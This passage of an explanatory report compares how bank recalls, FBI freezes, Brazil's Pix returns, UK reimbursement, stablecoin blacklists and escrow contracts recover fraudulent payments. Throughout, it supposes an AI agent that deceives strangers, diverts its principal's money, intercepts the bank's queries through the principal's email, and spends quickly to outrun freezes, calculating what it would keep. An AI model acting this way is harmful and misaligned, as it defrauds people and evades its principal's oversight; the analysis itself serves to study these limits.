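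### What an indemnity adds to a recall

In a hold harmless agreement, the sending bank promises to protect the receiving bank if that bank's customer sues over the returned $500. Article 4A already makes a sender liable for the receiving bank's losses and legal fees when the two agree to a cancellation, but a signed letter makes the promise explicit and can cover returns that Article 4A does not.

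The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) advises victims to contact their bank immediately and request a recall and any indemnity documents. It warns that banks differ in how much help they give.

The sending bank's indemnity does not guarantee that any money will be left to return. If the agent has spent $320 of a $500 transfer, the receiving bank can return the remaining $180 under the indemnity, but it has no duty to make up the other $320 itself.

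A receiving bank may also fail to respond while the money is still in the account. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudulent account after receiving a fake email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The buyers told their bank, and their real lawyers tried separately to reach the receiving bank, without success. After the buyers complained to the FBI, the receiving bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

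### The FBI's freezes

That request came from the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which was set up in 2018 and works from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). If a case meets its criteria, the team sends the transaction details to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze, according to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. It can also ask for freezes on accounts that later received the money.

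In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which fraudsters tried to take a total of $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. Foreign cases accounted for 326 of the incidents and $172 million of the frozen money. The FBI doesn't split the attempted theft between domestic and foreign cases, so its figures can't be used to test McKenzie's view that recovery is less likely across borders.

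The FBI calls the 58% a success rate but does not publish how much of the frozen money reached victims. Some of it did, since the report mentions reversed wires and returned funds. In a case involving a city government in Oregon, the US government filed a forfeiture action to recover stolen money. The 58% is still the relevant number for limiting what agents can spend.

The 58% rate is probably far above the rate for ordinary fraud. IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, and the team acted on about one in 260. The attempted thefts in those cases averaged nearly $300,000, while the average loss across all complaints was $20,699. The frozen $679 million equals about 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year, or 7% excluding complaints involving cryptocurrency. The 58% therefore describes only a small part of fraud, although the comparison is rough because the two totals may count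 losses differently.

The Oregon case also shows how one complaint can protect later victims. In March 2025 the team had asked a bank to freeze an account after a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to it. When the city sent over $6 million to the same account the next month, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled it. An agent that collected money from many people in one account could lose access to all the money after the first report.

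### Pix returns in Brazil

Brazil has gone further than the United States in making returns routine. Its central bank runs the instant payment system Pix, which has had a special return mechanism for fraud since 2021. The payer has 80 days from the transfer to make a claim (IstoÉ, *Pix*, 2026). Since October 2025, banks have had to put a dispute button in their apps (Banco Central do Brasil, *Relatório de Gestão do Pix*, 2026).

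The recipient's bank blocks whatever money it finds in the account and then has up to seven days to decide whether the claim shows fraud. If it accepts the claim, the payer's bank has 72 hours to request the return. The recipient's bank cannot ignore a claim as it might an informal call from another bank, but it returns only what is available in the account.

Victims usually recovered little of their money after a bank transfer arrived. According to Banco Central do Brasil's October 2025 presentation, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, victims had recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed value that year. The disputed value presumably includes claims that banks rejected, so the rate for genuine fraud was probably somewhat higher. The central bank blamed the low rate partly on a rule that let banks block and return money only from the first account that received it.

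A new version of the mechanism can also recover money from accounts it was later moved to. In the central bank's made-up example of a $1,000 fraud, the first account is empty, but three later ones return $200, $50 and $750. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) says banks had to adopt the new version by February 2, 2026, and the search was due to extend further down the chain of accounts on May 11. Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reports that the central bank has since confirmed this happened on schedule.

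José (2026) reported that victims could now get their money back within 11 days and that the change was expected to cut successful frauds by up to 40%. Both figures were forecasts from the month the rules became mandatory. In March the central bank was still developing indicators of how well the new version worked, and the 9.3% figure comes entirely from the old version.

The mechanism can also affect a recipient who has nothing left to return. If the recipient's bank accepts a fraud claim, it marks the recipient as a fraudster in a directory that all Pix institutions share. Since November 2024, banks have also had to restrict Pix transactions by any user they confirm was involved in Pix fraud. If an AI agent used the account, the mark would attach to the person or company that holds it.

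Dishonest payers have also abused the mechanism. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026), some merchants lost money twice in a scam that used fraudulent returns, and the central bank has extended the time for contesting such a return from 30 to 80 days. An honest agent selling reports through Pix would face the same risk of fraudulent returns.

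### Reimbursement in the UK

The UK has the highest figure of the three countries, but it measures reimbursement by banks rather than recovery of the transferred money. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers who were tricked into sending money over Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system. The rules also cover small businesses and charities, and victims have 13 months from the last payment to claim.

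The maximum reimbursement is £85,000, and the sending bank can usually deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. On a loss of £500, the sending bank could pay the victim £400 and collect £200 of that from the receiving bank. On a loss of £100,000, each bank would pay £42,500.

Victims received £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Consumers reported 438,300 claims, of which about 301,500 qualified. Banks can reject a claim if it is really a civil dispute, for example. The data also exclude international payments and transfers between two accounts at the same bank.

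The trade body UK Finance had reported a reimbursement rate of 61% for 2024. The PSR warns against comparing this directly with its own figures because the two datasets define scams differently. Even if the whole increase were real, banks could have paid for all of it with their own money. The PSR's figures come from sending banks and show how much victims received, not how much receiving banks recovered from fraudsters.

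| Programme | Period | What the rate is a share of | Result | The recipient's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Recovery Asset Team | 2025 | $1.16 billion of attempted theft in 3,900 incidents | 58% frozen | Blocked, with an unknown share returned |
| Pix return mechanism | Part of 2025 | The value of disputed Pix payments | 9.3% recovered | Returned to the payer |
| UK reimbursement | October 2024 to March 2026 | Losses in about 301,500 qualifying claims | 88% reimbursed | Unknown |

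If an agent deceived 100 strangers into sending it $500 each, it would lose the use of $29,000 at the FBI's rate and have $21,000 left. At Brazil's rate, it would have $45,350 left. Under the UK rules, the strangers could recover most of their losses even if the agent kept all $50,000. Brazil's rate is the best guide of the three for small payments because the mechanism handles everyday claims rather than a selection of very large ones.

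Reimbursement may still reduce fraud by making banks more careful. Because receiving banks pay half the cost, the rules encourage both sending and receiving banks to share information and stop or delay risky payments, according to the trade publication FF News. After an evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), the PSR announced that payment fraud had fallen by £73 million.

UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims are slow to report, such as romance and investment scams. Frontier dated each scam by its payment date, so it would have missed recent scams that nobody had yet reported. The fall may therefore be smaller than it looks, though this is no reason to think the banks' incentive is weak.

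### How much difference a fast report makes

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", and IstoÉ explains that an early report improves the chance of finding money to block. This is plausible, but none of the three sets of figures shows how the success rate changes with each hour or day of delay. The difference between 58% and 9.3% doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the FBI's cases also involve larger sums and a team that contacts the bank directly.

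For an agent, the effect of delay would depend on how quickly it spends. Take the price of $0.50 a minute for a graphics processor from the x402 white paper, and suppose the agent starts renting as soon as the $500 arrives:

| Time until the bank freezes the account | Left if the agent rents one processor | Left if it rents ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $470 | $200 |
| 4 hours | $380 | $0 |
| 12 hours | $140 | $0 |
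| 24 hours | $0 | $0 |

A stranger who waits until the next morning might recover a little in the first case and nothing in the second. If the agent saved the money instead, the full $500 would still be there on day 80, the last day for a Pix claim.

Many victims take much longer than a night to discover the fraud. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they have been scammed, according to UK Finance, and some scams continue for years. At $500 a payment, the average victim would have sent $4,850 before the first report. A long return window allows such late claims, but money can be recovered only if the recipient has kept some.

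### Holding a payment before it arrives

A bank can avoid this problem by delaying a suspicious payment. Since October 30, 2024, UK law has let the payer's bank hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, instead of the end of the next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

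Receiving banks can sometimes delay a payment too. FedNow allows a receiving bank more time to process a payment if the bank has reasonable cause to believe the recipient is not entitled to the money. In Brazil, the recipient's bank can place a precautionary block on a suspicious Pix payment for up to 72 hours.

While a payment is on hold, the agent has obtained nothing, so it doesn't matter how fast it could have spent the money. In the deception, an overnight hold would have been enough, because the stranger realised the truth by morning. A hold of four business days would do little for a romance-scam victim who still believes the story when it ends. The bank also has to become suspicious before it will hold a payment, and a single payment of $500 to an ordinary account may look like any other.

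In the diversion, a hold helps only if the bank reaches the principal. An agent that runs its principal's email account might receive the bank's question and answer it. The UK power may also not cover an agent that misuses its principal's account, since the law refers to dishonesty by another person and an agent is not a legal person.

According to Banco Central do Brasil, individuals can send at most R$200 per Pix payment and R$1,000 per day from a device they have not registered with their bank. This limit applies whether or not anyone finds the payment suspicious. An agent that used its principal's bank login from a new computer could therefore take at most R$1,000 on the first day, unless it also registered the computer.

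### When the recipient is an AI agent

These figures all come from reported frauds, and presumably nearly all the recipients were human. The recovery procedures, like chargebacks, should work the same way on an agent's account, but the recovery rates are much less likely to be the same.

Brazil's 9.3% recovery rate reflects the behaviour of human fraudsters, who expect a complaint and have good reason to empty the account first. The rate could be far higher for an agent that was building up savings in a bank account, because there would be more left for a bank to find. An agent that bought computing power within minutes of being paid could push the rate below Brazil's, particularly if its victims took days to complain.

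The procedures also require fraud or an error, which makes them narrower than chargebacks. IstoÉ notes that the Pix mechanism does not cover ordinary commercial disagreements, such as when an honest seller delivers the wrong product. A payment to a fake shop that disappears with the money may qualify, but a customer who was disappointed with the agent's report would get nothing back.

The customer who bought the report with the invented interviews has a better claim but could easily be too late. In the earlier example, the card issuer filed the dispute on day 95 and the customer won. A Pix claim would have expired on day 80. In the UK, the customer would still have had time, but the bank might have classed the complaint as a civil dispute. With a SEPA instant transfer, a recall for fraud would still have been possible, but the seller could have refused to return the money.

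If the agent in the diversion had paid the cloud company by bank transfer, the company would probably still have the $500 months later, so a bank could easily find it. But the company would have little reason to consent to the principal's recall request, because it delivered the computing time that the agent ordered.

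## How much stablecoin issuers can freeze, and how fast

A stablecoin issuer can freeze its own tokens without anyone's consent, whereas a bank recall requires consent. It can do so even if only an AI agent can use the wallet's key. The finality of blockchain transfers doesn't prevent a freeze, because a freeze blocks future transfers without reversing past ones.

Issuers' power to freeze tokens covers most of the money agents spend, since x402 payments are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation. How well a freeze limits an agent depends on how quickly Tether and Circle act, and on whether the money is still in their tokens when they do.

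### What happens to a frozen token

A stablecoin exists as entries in a smart contract that list how many tokens each address has. Tether and Circle each control a blacklist inside their contract (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*).

Suppose the deceived stranger sent the agent $500 in USDC, and Circle then put the agent's address on the list. When the agent signs a payment, the contract checks the list before changing any balance and rejects the payment, even though the signature is valid. The agent still has 500 USDC but can't spend it or redeem it for dollars. An x402 payment in USDC goes through the same contract, so it would fail too.

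The block applies to only one token. If the wallet also contained $500 in ether, the agent could still spend it, because ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer or blacklist.

Tether can also destroy blacklisted tokens and issue new ones, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an automated news report. If the stranger had paid in USDT, Tether could blacklist the agent's address, destroy the 500 tokens there and create 500 at the stranger's address, even if only the agent could use the key. The original transfer would remain on the ledger, but the stranger would have the money back.

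Circle's contract has no equivalent function for reissuing tokens. If Circle created 500 new USDC for the stranger, the agent's 500 would still exist, and 1,000 tokens would have a claim on $500 of reserves. Somebody with legal authority would first have to decide that the old tokens were worthless. Frozen USDC is therefore more likely to stay frozen until a court rules.

### Circle's policy and the Drift theft

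The two companies have long disagreed about when to use these powers. Until recently, Circle's position was that it would act only after a court order, according to Weeks and Kharif. Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, describes the condition slightly more broadly, as direction from law enforcement or the courts. The difference matters because an official can make a request in minutes, but a judge may need days.

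The policy faced its hardest test on April 1, 2026, when hackers robbed Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Kubinec puts the loss at $285 million. DL News' *Drift degen sues Circle, alleging stablecoin giant ‘did nothing’ during $295m hack* (2026) puts it at more than $295 million and reports that the hackers got away with $230 million because several smaller companies froze some of the rest. Investigators attributed the theft to North Korea.

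Much of the money was in USDC while the hackers were moving it, and Circle didn't freeze it, even though people began alerting the company on social media within an hour. According to a lawsuit that a Drift customer filed later that month, the hackers needed about eight hours to get the money out of Circle's reach. The customer sued on behalf of all Drift investors and accuses Circle of negligence and of aiding the theft.

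Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that a private company freezing its users' money at its own discretion would create a "moral quandary". Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest agreed, arguing that if social media pressure could trigger a freeze, anyone who complained loudly enough could cause one. That worry is fair for ordinary disputes but less persuasive for Drift, where the theft was visible on a public ledger and Circle had most of a working day to check.

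Critics also say that Drift was part of a pattern. The pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT has listed 15 thefts in which Circle allegedly did very little. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also argue that such inaction may encourage thieves to use USDC, which they would otherwise avoid because Circle can freeze it.

### Tether's policy

Tether freezes funds both on official request and on its own judgement. In a statement quoted in Bitcoin News' *tether freezes funds in 41 wallets*, it extended its sanctions controls from direct customers to anyone holding USDT, which it described as a voluntary step to help regulators and law enforcement. One of the wallets it froze was connected to an earlier $625 million theft.

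Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, considers Tether's approach more successful than Circle's. But Weeks and Kharif report complaints that Tether is inconsistent. It has sometimes let suspect tokens move freely and at other times held tokens indefinitely, and some customers say it charged them a fee to return their money.

Tether also gains commercially from being seen as helpful. After the Drift theft, it offered the platform $127.5 million in loans and grants on the condition that Drift switch from USDC to USDT. Other partners were to add $20 million. The total is about half of what Drift lost, and it counts as reimbursement because none of it came from the thieves.

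A late freeze can't help much. When thieves robbed the exchange Bitget in September 2026, freezes covered only about $318,000 because the thieves had already converted most of what they took.

### An hour in October

The largest test came on October 29, 2026, when attackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. This time both companies moved quickly. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, gives the following times for that afternoon in New York:

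| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 pm | The attackers begin to empty Binance's wallets |
| 4:38 pm | Monahan suspects a theft and contacts Tether |
| Before 5:08 pm | Tether and Circle begin freezing tokens |
| 5:15 pm | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a potential security issue |
| 5:18 pm | Allaire announces that Circle has frozen more than $800 million |
| About 5:25 pm | Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, announces more than $1.5 billion |

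The first freezes therefore came before Binance had told the public that anything was wrong, but they were still slower than the theft. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs found that most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

Circle's speed is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for a judge. Weeks and Kharif report that both companies acted at the request of Binance and the US government, and Daodu reports that Circle worked with law enforcement. Acting on such requests would satisfy the looser version of Circle's policy but not the stricter one.

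None of the three thefts is known to be the work of an AI acting for itself. TRM Labs and other analysts attribute the Binance theft to a North Korean hacking unit. The attackers used Binance's internal AI tool, but the exchange's investigation did not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft autonomously, according to Chowdhary.

### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the amount stolen from Binance range from $6.2 billion to $6.4 billion, largely because the price of the assets kept changing. TRM Labs valued them at $6.36 billion when they left Binance and $6.23 billion when it published its findings, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Elliptic, another analysis company, estimated $6.43 billion.

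Reports differ more on the amount frozen. Some say Tether froze about $975 million, while Ardoino announced $1.567 billion. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) found no explanation for the gap. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), relying on TRM Labs, reports that Tether first froze $971 million, 37 minutes after the main theft. Ardoino's figure is probably higher because it includes later freezes.

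The same explanation may fit Circle. It froze $823 million according to early reports, but Weeks and Kharif, writing almost four weeks later, give $1.1 billion. By then, the US government was trying to claim the same amount in USDC.

The wider totals also include smaller companies and one blockchain's governors. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) gives a total of about $2.7 billion.

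| Total frozen | Who gives it | What it covers | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Novaknown, from TRM Labs | The first freezes by Tether and Circle | 28% |
| $2.4 billion | Chowdhary | Mainly Tether and Circle, within hours | 38% |
| $2.7 billion | TRM Labs | All freezes | 42% |
| $2.8 billion | Basis Desk, from Elliptic | Stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum network | 44% |
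| $2.85 billion | Binance, November 3 | Assets frozen or intercepted | 45% |
| $3 billion | Binance, October 30 | An early, rounded estimate | 48% |

Daodu lists freezes of about $40 million in a stablecoin issued by Ripple and $29 million in two tokens from World Liberty Financial. Adding Tether's $1.567 billion, Circle's later figure of $1.1 billion and roughly $30 million on Arbitrum brings the total to just under $2.8 billion, so a figure of 42% to 45% looks sound.

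Most of the rest was in assets that no company controls. At the end of October the attackers still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which TRM Labs valued at about $2.4 billion. That leaves roughly $1.3 billion that was neither frozen nor part of those holdings.

The FBI's team froze a similar share of the money in its bank transfer cases, 58%, and those cases were also large and carefully selected. The two rates were limited by different things, though. A bank could have blocked any of the accounts in the FBI's cases, whereas over a third of the Binance money was in bitcoin and ether, where acting faster would have made no difference.

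### The same delays for an agent with $500

An agent that received $500 and immediately started renting ten graphics processors at $0.50 a minute each would have $315 left after 37 minutes, the delay before Tether's first Binance freeze. It would have nothing left after eight hours, the length of the Drift theft. If it rented only one processor, it would still have $260 after eight hours.

These delays would be far longer for a small fraud. Tether reacted in minutes because a well-known researcher called the company about what turned out to be the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. A stranger who has lost $500 may not know whom to call, and would probably have to persuade the police to make the request. Freezes are therefore more likely to limit an agent that has saved millions than one that takes small sums and spends them.

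An agent's honest earnings are even safer. Neither company says it freezes money because an AI controls it, so a blacklist would pose little risk to the agent that sold $60,000 of good reports. Either company might still freeze the money if officials treated it as the proceeds of a crime, or if the principal could show that the agent had taken it.

### How much has reached victims

Tether had frozen more than $4 billion in USDT and Circle more than $1 billion in USDC before the Binance theft, according to research by Griffin and colleagues cited in *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026). The Binance freezes would have added over a third to Tether's total and roughly doubled Circle's.

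Tether has returned much less than it has frozen. Basis Desk estimates that it has returned about $1.2 billion in past cases. That is at most 30% of the $4 billion frozen, and the true share is probably lower because Tether has frozen more since. Some frozen money may never have had a private victim, for example if Tether blocked it under sanctions. There is no comparable figure for Circle, and its contract makes returns harder.

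The freezes in the Binance case took about an hour, but the legal work has taken much longer. On November 12 the US Justice Department announced that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. Four days later, *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026) noted that nobody had received anything and that the department had announced no date or claims process.

On November 23, the US government asked a court for ownership of more than $1.1 billion as part of an effort to help Binance recover its losses, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) identifies the money as USDC. Circle's contract can block the tokens, but a court has to decide who legally owns them.

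Binance is also trying to recover the money. It obtained an Abu Dhabi court order that requires 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026). The court set a hearing for December 1 on whether the freeze should continue.

Binance's customers do not have to wait for either court, because the exchange promised to cover their losses from an emergency fund and its own money. The attackers have lost the use of nearly half of what they took, but Binance bears the loss unless the courts return the frozen tokens.

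The result is still much better than after the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025, for which Basis Desk gives a recovery rate of about 3%. The comparison somewhat overstates the success of the Binance response, because it compares money frozen after the Binance theft with money recovered after the Bybit theft.

### Wrongful freezes

Freezing stolen tokens can also hurt innocent people. Daodu warns that a stablecoin issuer may blacklist someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens in a private trade. This could happen to the seller in the diversion. If the agent pays an honest seller $500 of the principal's USDC, and Circle freezes the tokens after the seller has provided the computing time, the seller loses both the payment and the computing time.

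In *Crypto* (2026), the economist Michel Santi calls issuer freezes a private justice system with no judge and no deadline. A person whose savings are wrongly frozen may be unable to pay the rent and may have no set procedure for getting the decision reviewed. Santi adds that the companies earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in interest on frozen money. This is plausible, because a stablecoin issuer keeps the interest on the reserves behind its tokens, and at a 4% yield, $2.4 billion would earn about $263,000 a day.

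The interest on the reserves gives a company some reason to return money slowly. It is weaker evidence that companies freeze too much, because people would leave a stablecoin that they expected to be frozen without cause, and the reserves would shrink.

Automating the decision would make freezes faster but could multiply mistakes. Juvinski and colleagues trained software to recognise suspicious wallets, using the transfer records of about 55 million addresses that had used USDT or USDC on Ethereum. They identified 363,887 of the addresses, or 0.7%, as malicious or suspicious. If a program caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag about 327,000 suspicious addresses and 546,000 innocent ones. If every flagged address were frozen, more than six in ten freezes would be mistakes.

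Juvinski and colleagues present their system as a way to help compliance staff decide which wallets to examine, and say it can't establish that anyone has laundered money. That seems the right use for it, partly because a program that froze wallets by itself would be a serious risk for honest AI agents, whose payments may look unusual just because they are fast and frequent.

Stablecoin issuers could adopt a policy between Circle's original one and Tether's, modeled on the UK's short holds on suspicious bank payments. An issuer would freeze tokens immediately and release them unless a court confirmed the freeze within a few days. This would have allowed Circle to act during the Drift theft, and it would answer most of Santi's objection. The Binance case has roughly followed this sequence, reaching the courts two weeks after the freeze, but no rule required the companies to let a court decide.

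### When a network's governors step in

Ether has no issuer, but on some networks a small group of people can still move it. Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, meaning it relies on Ethereum but processes transactions more cheaply. Its 12-member Security Council can make emergency changes to its software if nine members agree.

Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council used that power against the Binance attackers on October 30. It temporarily replaced the software that passes transactions into Arbitrum, which let it make two transfers from the attackers' address without its key. These moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own ARB tokens to a holding address.

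The amount was small, about $19 million in ether and $12 million in ARB, or 0.5% of the theft. But the transfer is a clear exception to the rule that nobody can move coins without a valid signature. It also went further than a freeze, because the coins are no longer recorded as the attackers'. The network's token holders and the legal authorities still have to decide who gets them.

The council had done the same in April, against someone who had exploited a service called KelpDAO. Two interventions in one year suggest that this is becoming established practice on Arbitrum. Ethereum's main network has no such council, and no intervention like the one after the DAO theft has recovered the ether that the Binance attackers hold there.

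Similar interventions may be possible on other networks. According to the tracking site L2BEAT, 79 of 83 layer-2 networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. An agent that keeps its ether on one of these networks relies on whoever can change the software not to interfere. Nine people are unlikely to coordinate an intervention over $500, so here too larger holdings are more exposed.

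### Bitcoin that officials reached years later

Bitcoin has no issuer or council that can freeze coins, but Binance has tried to use court orders. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the exchange obtained orders from the Abu Dhabi court and delivered them to the suspected wallets as notices attached to Bitcoin transactions, in English, Korean and Chinese. The wallets held about 21,543 bitcoin, worth some $1.6 billion.

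The notices do not stop the coins from moving. They may still be useful, because an exchange or buyer who later accepts the coins will find it harder to claim they didn't know the coins were stolen. That could reduce the bitcoin's value to the attackers, though nobody knows yet by how much.

The best precedent for getting bitcoin back is the 2016 theft of about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex, which McKenzie discusses. In February 2022, US officials seized about 94,000 of the coins after a search of a suspect's online account led them to the keys. That was nearly four-fifths of the stolen bitcoin, a higher share than was frozen after the Binance theft.

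The recovered part was worth $3.6 billion in 2022, about 50 times the value of the whole theft in 2016, because the price of bitcoin had risen. Victims can't count on such a recovery, which succeeded because most of the coins were still unspent after more than five years and because officials could search a person who had the keys.

An AI agent that saved bitcoin would meet the first condition. Whether it met the second would depend on where its key was stored and who ran the computers. If the key were on a server owned by the principal or a cloud company, officials could serve a warrant on the owner, as they would if a person held the bitcoin. If the agent ran on hardware designed to keep even its owner from reading the data, a warrant might produce nothing.

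### What US law will require

The United States will soon require stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their coins. Under the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any lawful order and does so.

The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and it must be open to review or appeal. Burning means destroying tokens, which Tether can already do.

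The Act also requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means, policies and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. This is one of their anti-money-laundering obligations, and its wording does not mention an order.

Foreign issuers that want American customers must also meet this requirement, because exchanges and similar businesses may not offer a foreign stablecoin in the United States unless its issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. This affects USDT, whose issuer, Tether, has its headquarters in El Salvador.

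These provisions take effect on the earlier of two dates: January 18, 2027, which is 18 months after the Act became law, or 120 days after the federal regulators issue final rules. The OCC issued its final rule on October 21, 2026, and 120 days after that is February 18, 2027, so the OCC's rule does not bring the date forward.

Under the Act's definition of a lawful order, as under Circle's original policy, a public authority decides and the affected person can appeal. The definition sets no deadline in hours, so a company could comply fully with an order that arrived the day after a theft like Drift's and find nothing left to freeze. The Act also does not require a company to return frozen tokens to a victim unless an order requires it.

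The issuer of any stablecoin lawfully issued in the United States will be able to stop an AI agent's payments in it. The authorities will still need a legal ground for each order to do so, and the fact that an agent holds a large sum is not one in itself.

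## What escrow and refund contracts can restore

A freeze depends on a company or an official deciding to act, and it may still leave the victim with nothing. In a refund contract, the buyer and seller agree before the payment that somebody may return the money, and software on the blockchain enforces the agreement.

In September 2025, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, said the company was considering whether transactions could be reversible, "but at the same time, we want settlement finality", according to PYMNTS's *Circle Exploring Refunds in Cases of Fraud or Disputes*. Some people in the industry regarded the idea of reversible transactions as heresy.

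Tarbert spoke of some reversibility for fraud, on certain blockchains, if all the parties agreed, but Circle did not propose letting anyone undo an ordinary USDC transfer. ForkLog reported that Arc, a blockchain Circle was building for financial institutions, would have no direct reversals, but that a second layer would let the parties agree on payments in the opposite direction. A year later, Tarbert (2026) told Congress in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System* that settlement on Arc is "100% final and irreversible". The two positions are compatible because an agreed payment back, like a chargeback, is a second payment that leaves the first one final.

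The seller has to agree to refunds before the payment, because a dishonest seller would not consent afterwards. Card networks get that agreement in advance and make the acquirer pay if the seller can't. Most refund contracts have no acquirer to cover the refund, so they rely on withholding the money from the seller.

### Circle's Refund Protocol

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a smart contract that holds a stablecoin payment while an arbiter settles any dispute. Suppose a customer uses it to buy the agent's $500 report:

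1. The customer sends 500 USDC to the contract and names the seller and an address for any refund.
2. The contract holds the tokens for a lockup period that the arbiter has set. The seller treats the order as paid but can't spend the money.
3. If the customer complains, the seller can give a refund, or the arbiter can order one over the seller's objection. The refund can go only to the address that the customer named.
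4. If the lockup ends without a refund, the seller withdraws the money and doesn't need the arbiter's permission.

The arbiter therefore can't send the money to an address it chooses or hold it forever. Circle acknowledges that a dishonest arbiter could still buy something through another address, keep the purchase and approve its own refund.

Sellers dislike waiting, so the arbiter may also release money early for a fee that the seller accepts. Circle gives the example of an arbiter that keeps back only 5% of receipts. If the agent that sells $10,000 of reports a month had a 120-day lockup, a contract that held everything would contain the last four months' sales of $40,000, enough to refund every customer. At 5% it would contain $2,000. The shortfall of $38,000 is slightly larger than the $34,000 left by a 10% card reserve.

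Circle's arbiter can fill the gap from its own balance and record a debt, which the seller's later payments will repay. If the seller is an agent that stops selling, the arbiter would bear the loss, much as an acquirer does, except that an acquirer has to pay and the arbiter can choose not to.

The design also suits large payments better than small ones. Sellers pay a network fee that grows with the number of payments they withdraw, so withdrawing $100 that arrived in 100 payments costs roughly ten times as much as withdrawing $100 that arrived in ten.

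### The Commerce Payments Protocol

Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify launched the Commerce Payments Protocol in 2025. It imitates the authorisation stage of a card payment. An escrow contract holds the buyer's money, and an operator, which may be a company or a program, carries out most of the steps. Shopify lists six operations:

| Operation | What happens to the money | Who starts it |
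|---|---|---|
| Authorise | It moves from the buyer to the escrow contract | The operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Capture | It moves from the contract to the seller, in full or in parts | The operator |
| Charge | It moves through the contract to the seller in one step | The operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Void | Uncaptured money returns to the buyer | The operator |
| Reclaim | Uncaptured money returns to the buyer after the authorisation expires | The buyer |
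| Refund | The buyer gets captured money back, before a deadline | The operator |

The buyer's signature fixes the seller, the maximum amount and the deadlines, and the operator can't change them. But the operator decides when to capture the payment, and the contract does not require proof of delivery. After capture, the buyer can no longer reclaim the payment.

Refunds after capture also give buyers limited protection. In the first version of the protocol, the refund comes from the wallet of someone who has signed permission, such as the seller or the operator. A dishonest seller can refuse to sign, and after the deadline the payment is final. None of the protocol's six operations lets a buyer take captured money from an unwilling seller, although Fortune (2025) reported that the protocol would handle chargebacks.

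### Matching the escrow to the delivery

Mohammadkhani and colleagues designed the Agentic Settlement Protocol to run on top of this kind of escrow when delivery comes later. A hotel's booking system reserves a room and the escrow contract holds the money, each for a limited time and on its own timer. If the reservation lapses first, the buyer's money stays in escrow for a room that somebody else may take. If the escrow lapses first, the hotel may confirm a room and find that the buyer has taken the money back.

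The protocol prevents the second failure by putting three deadlines in order:

*C* + *M* < *E* ≤ *H* − *d*

*C* is the last moment at which the hotel may confirm the booking, *E* is when the buyer can reclaim the money, and *H* is when the hotel's reservation lapses. *M* is the time the operator needs to get the capture onto the blockchain, and *d* allows for differences between clocks. The proposed values are under five minutes for *M* and 30 seconds for *d*. If the hotel reserves a room until 12:30, for example, the escrow could expire at 12:29 and the deadline for confirming could be 12:23. If the operator is still too slow and the buyer reclaims the money for a confirmed room, the operator has to pay the hotel from its own funds.

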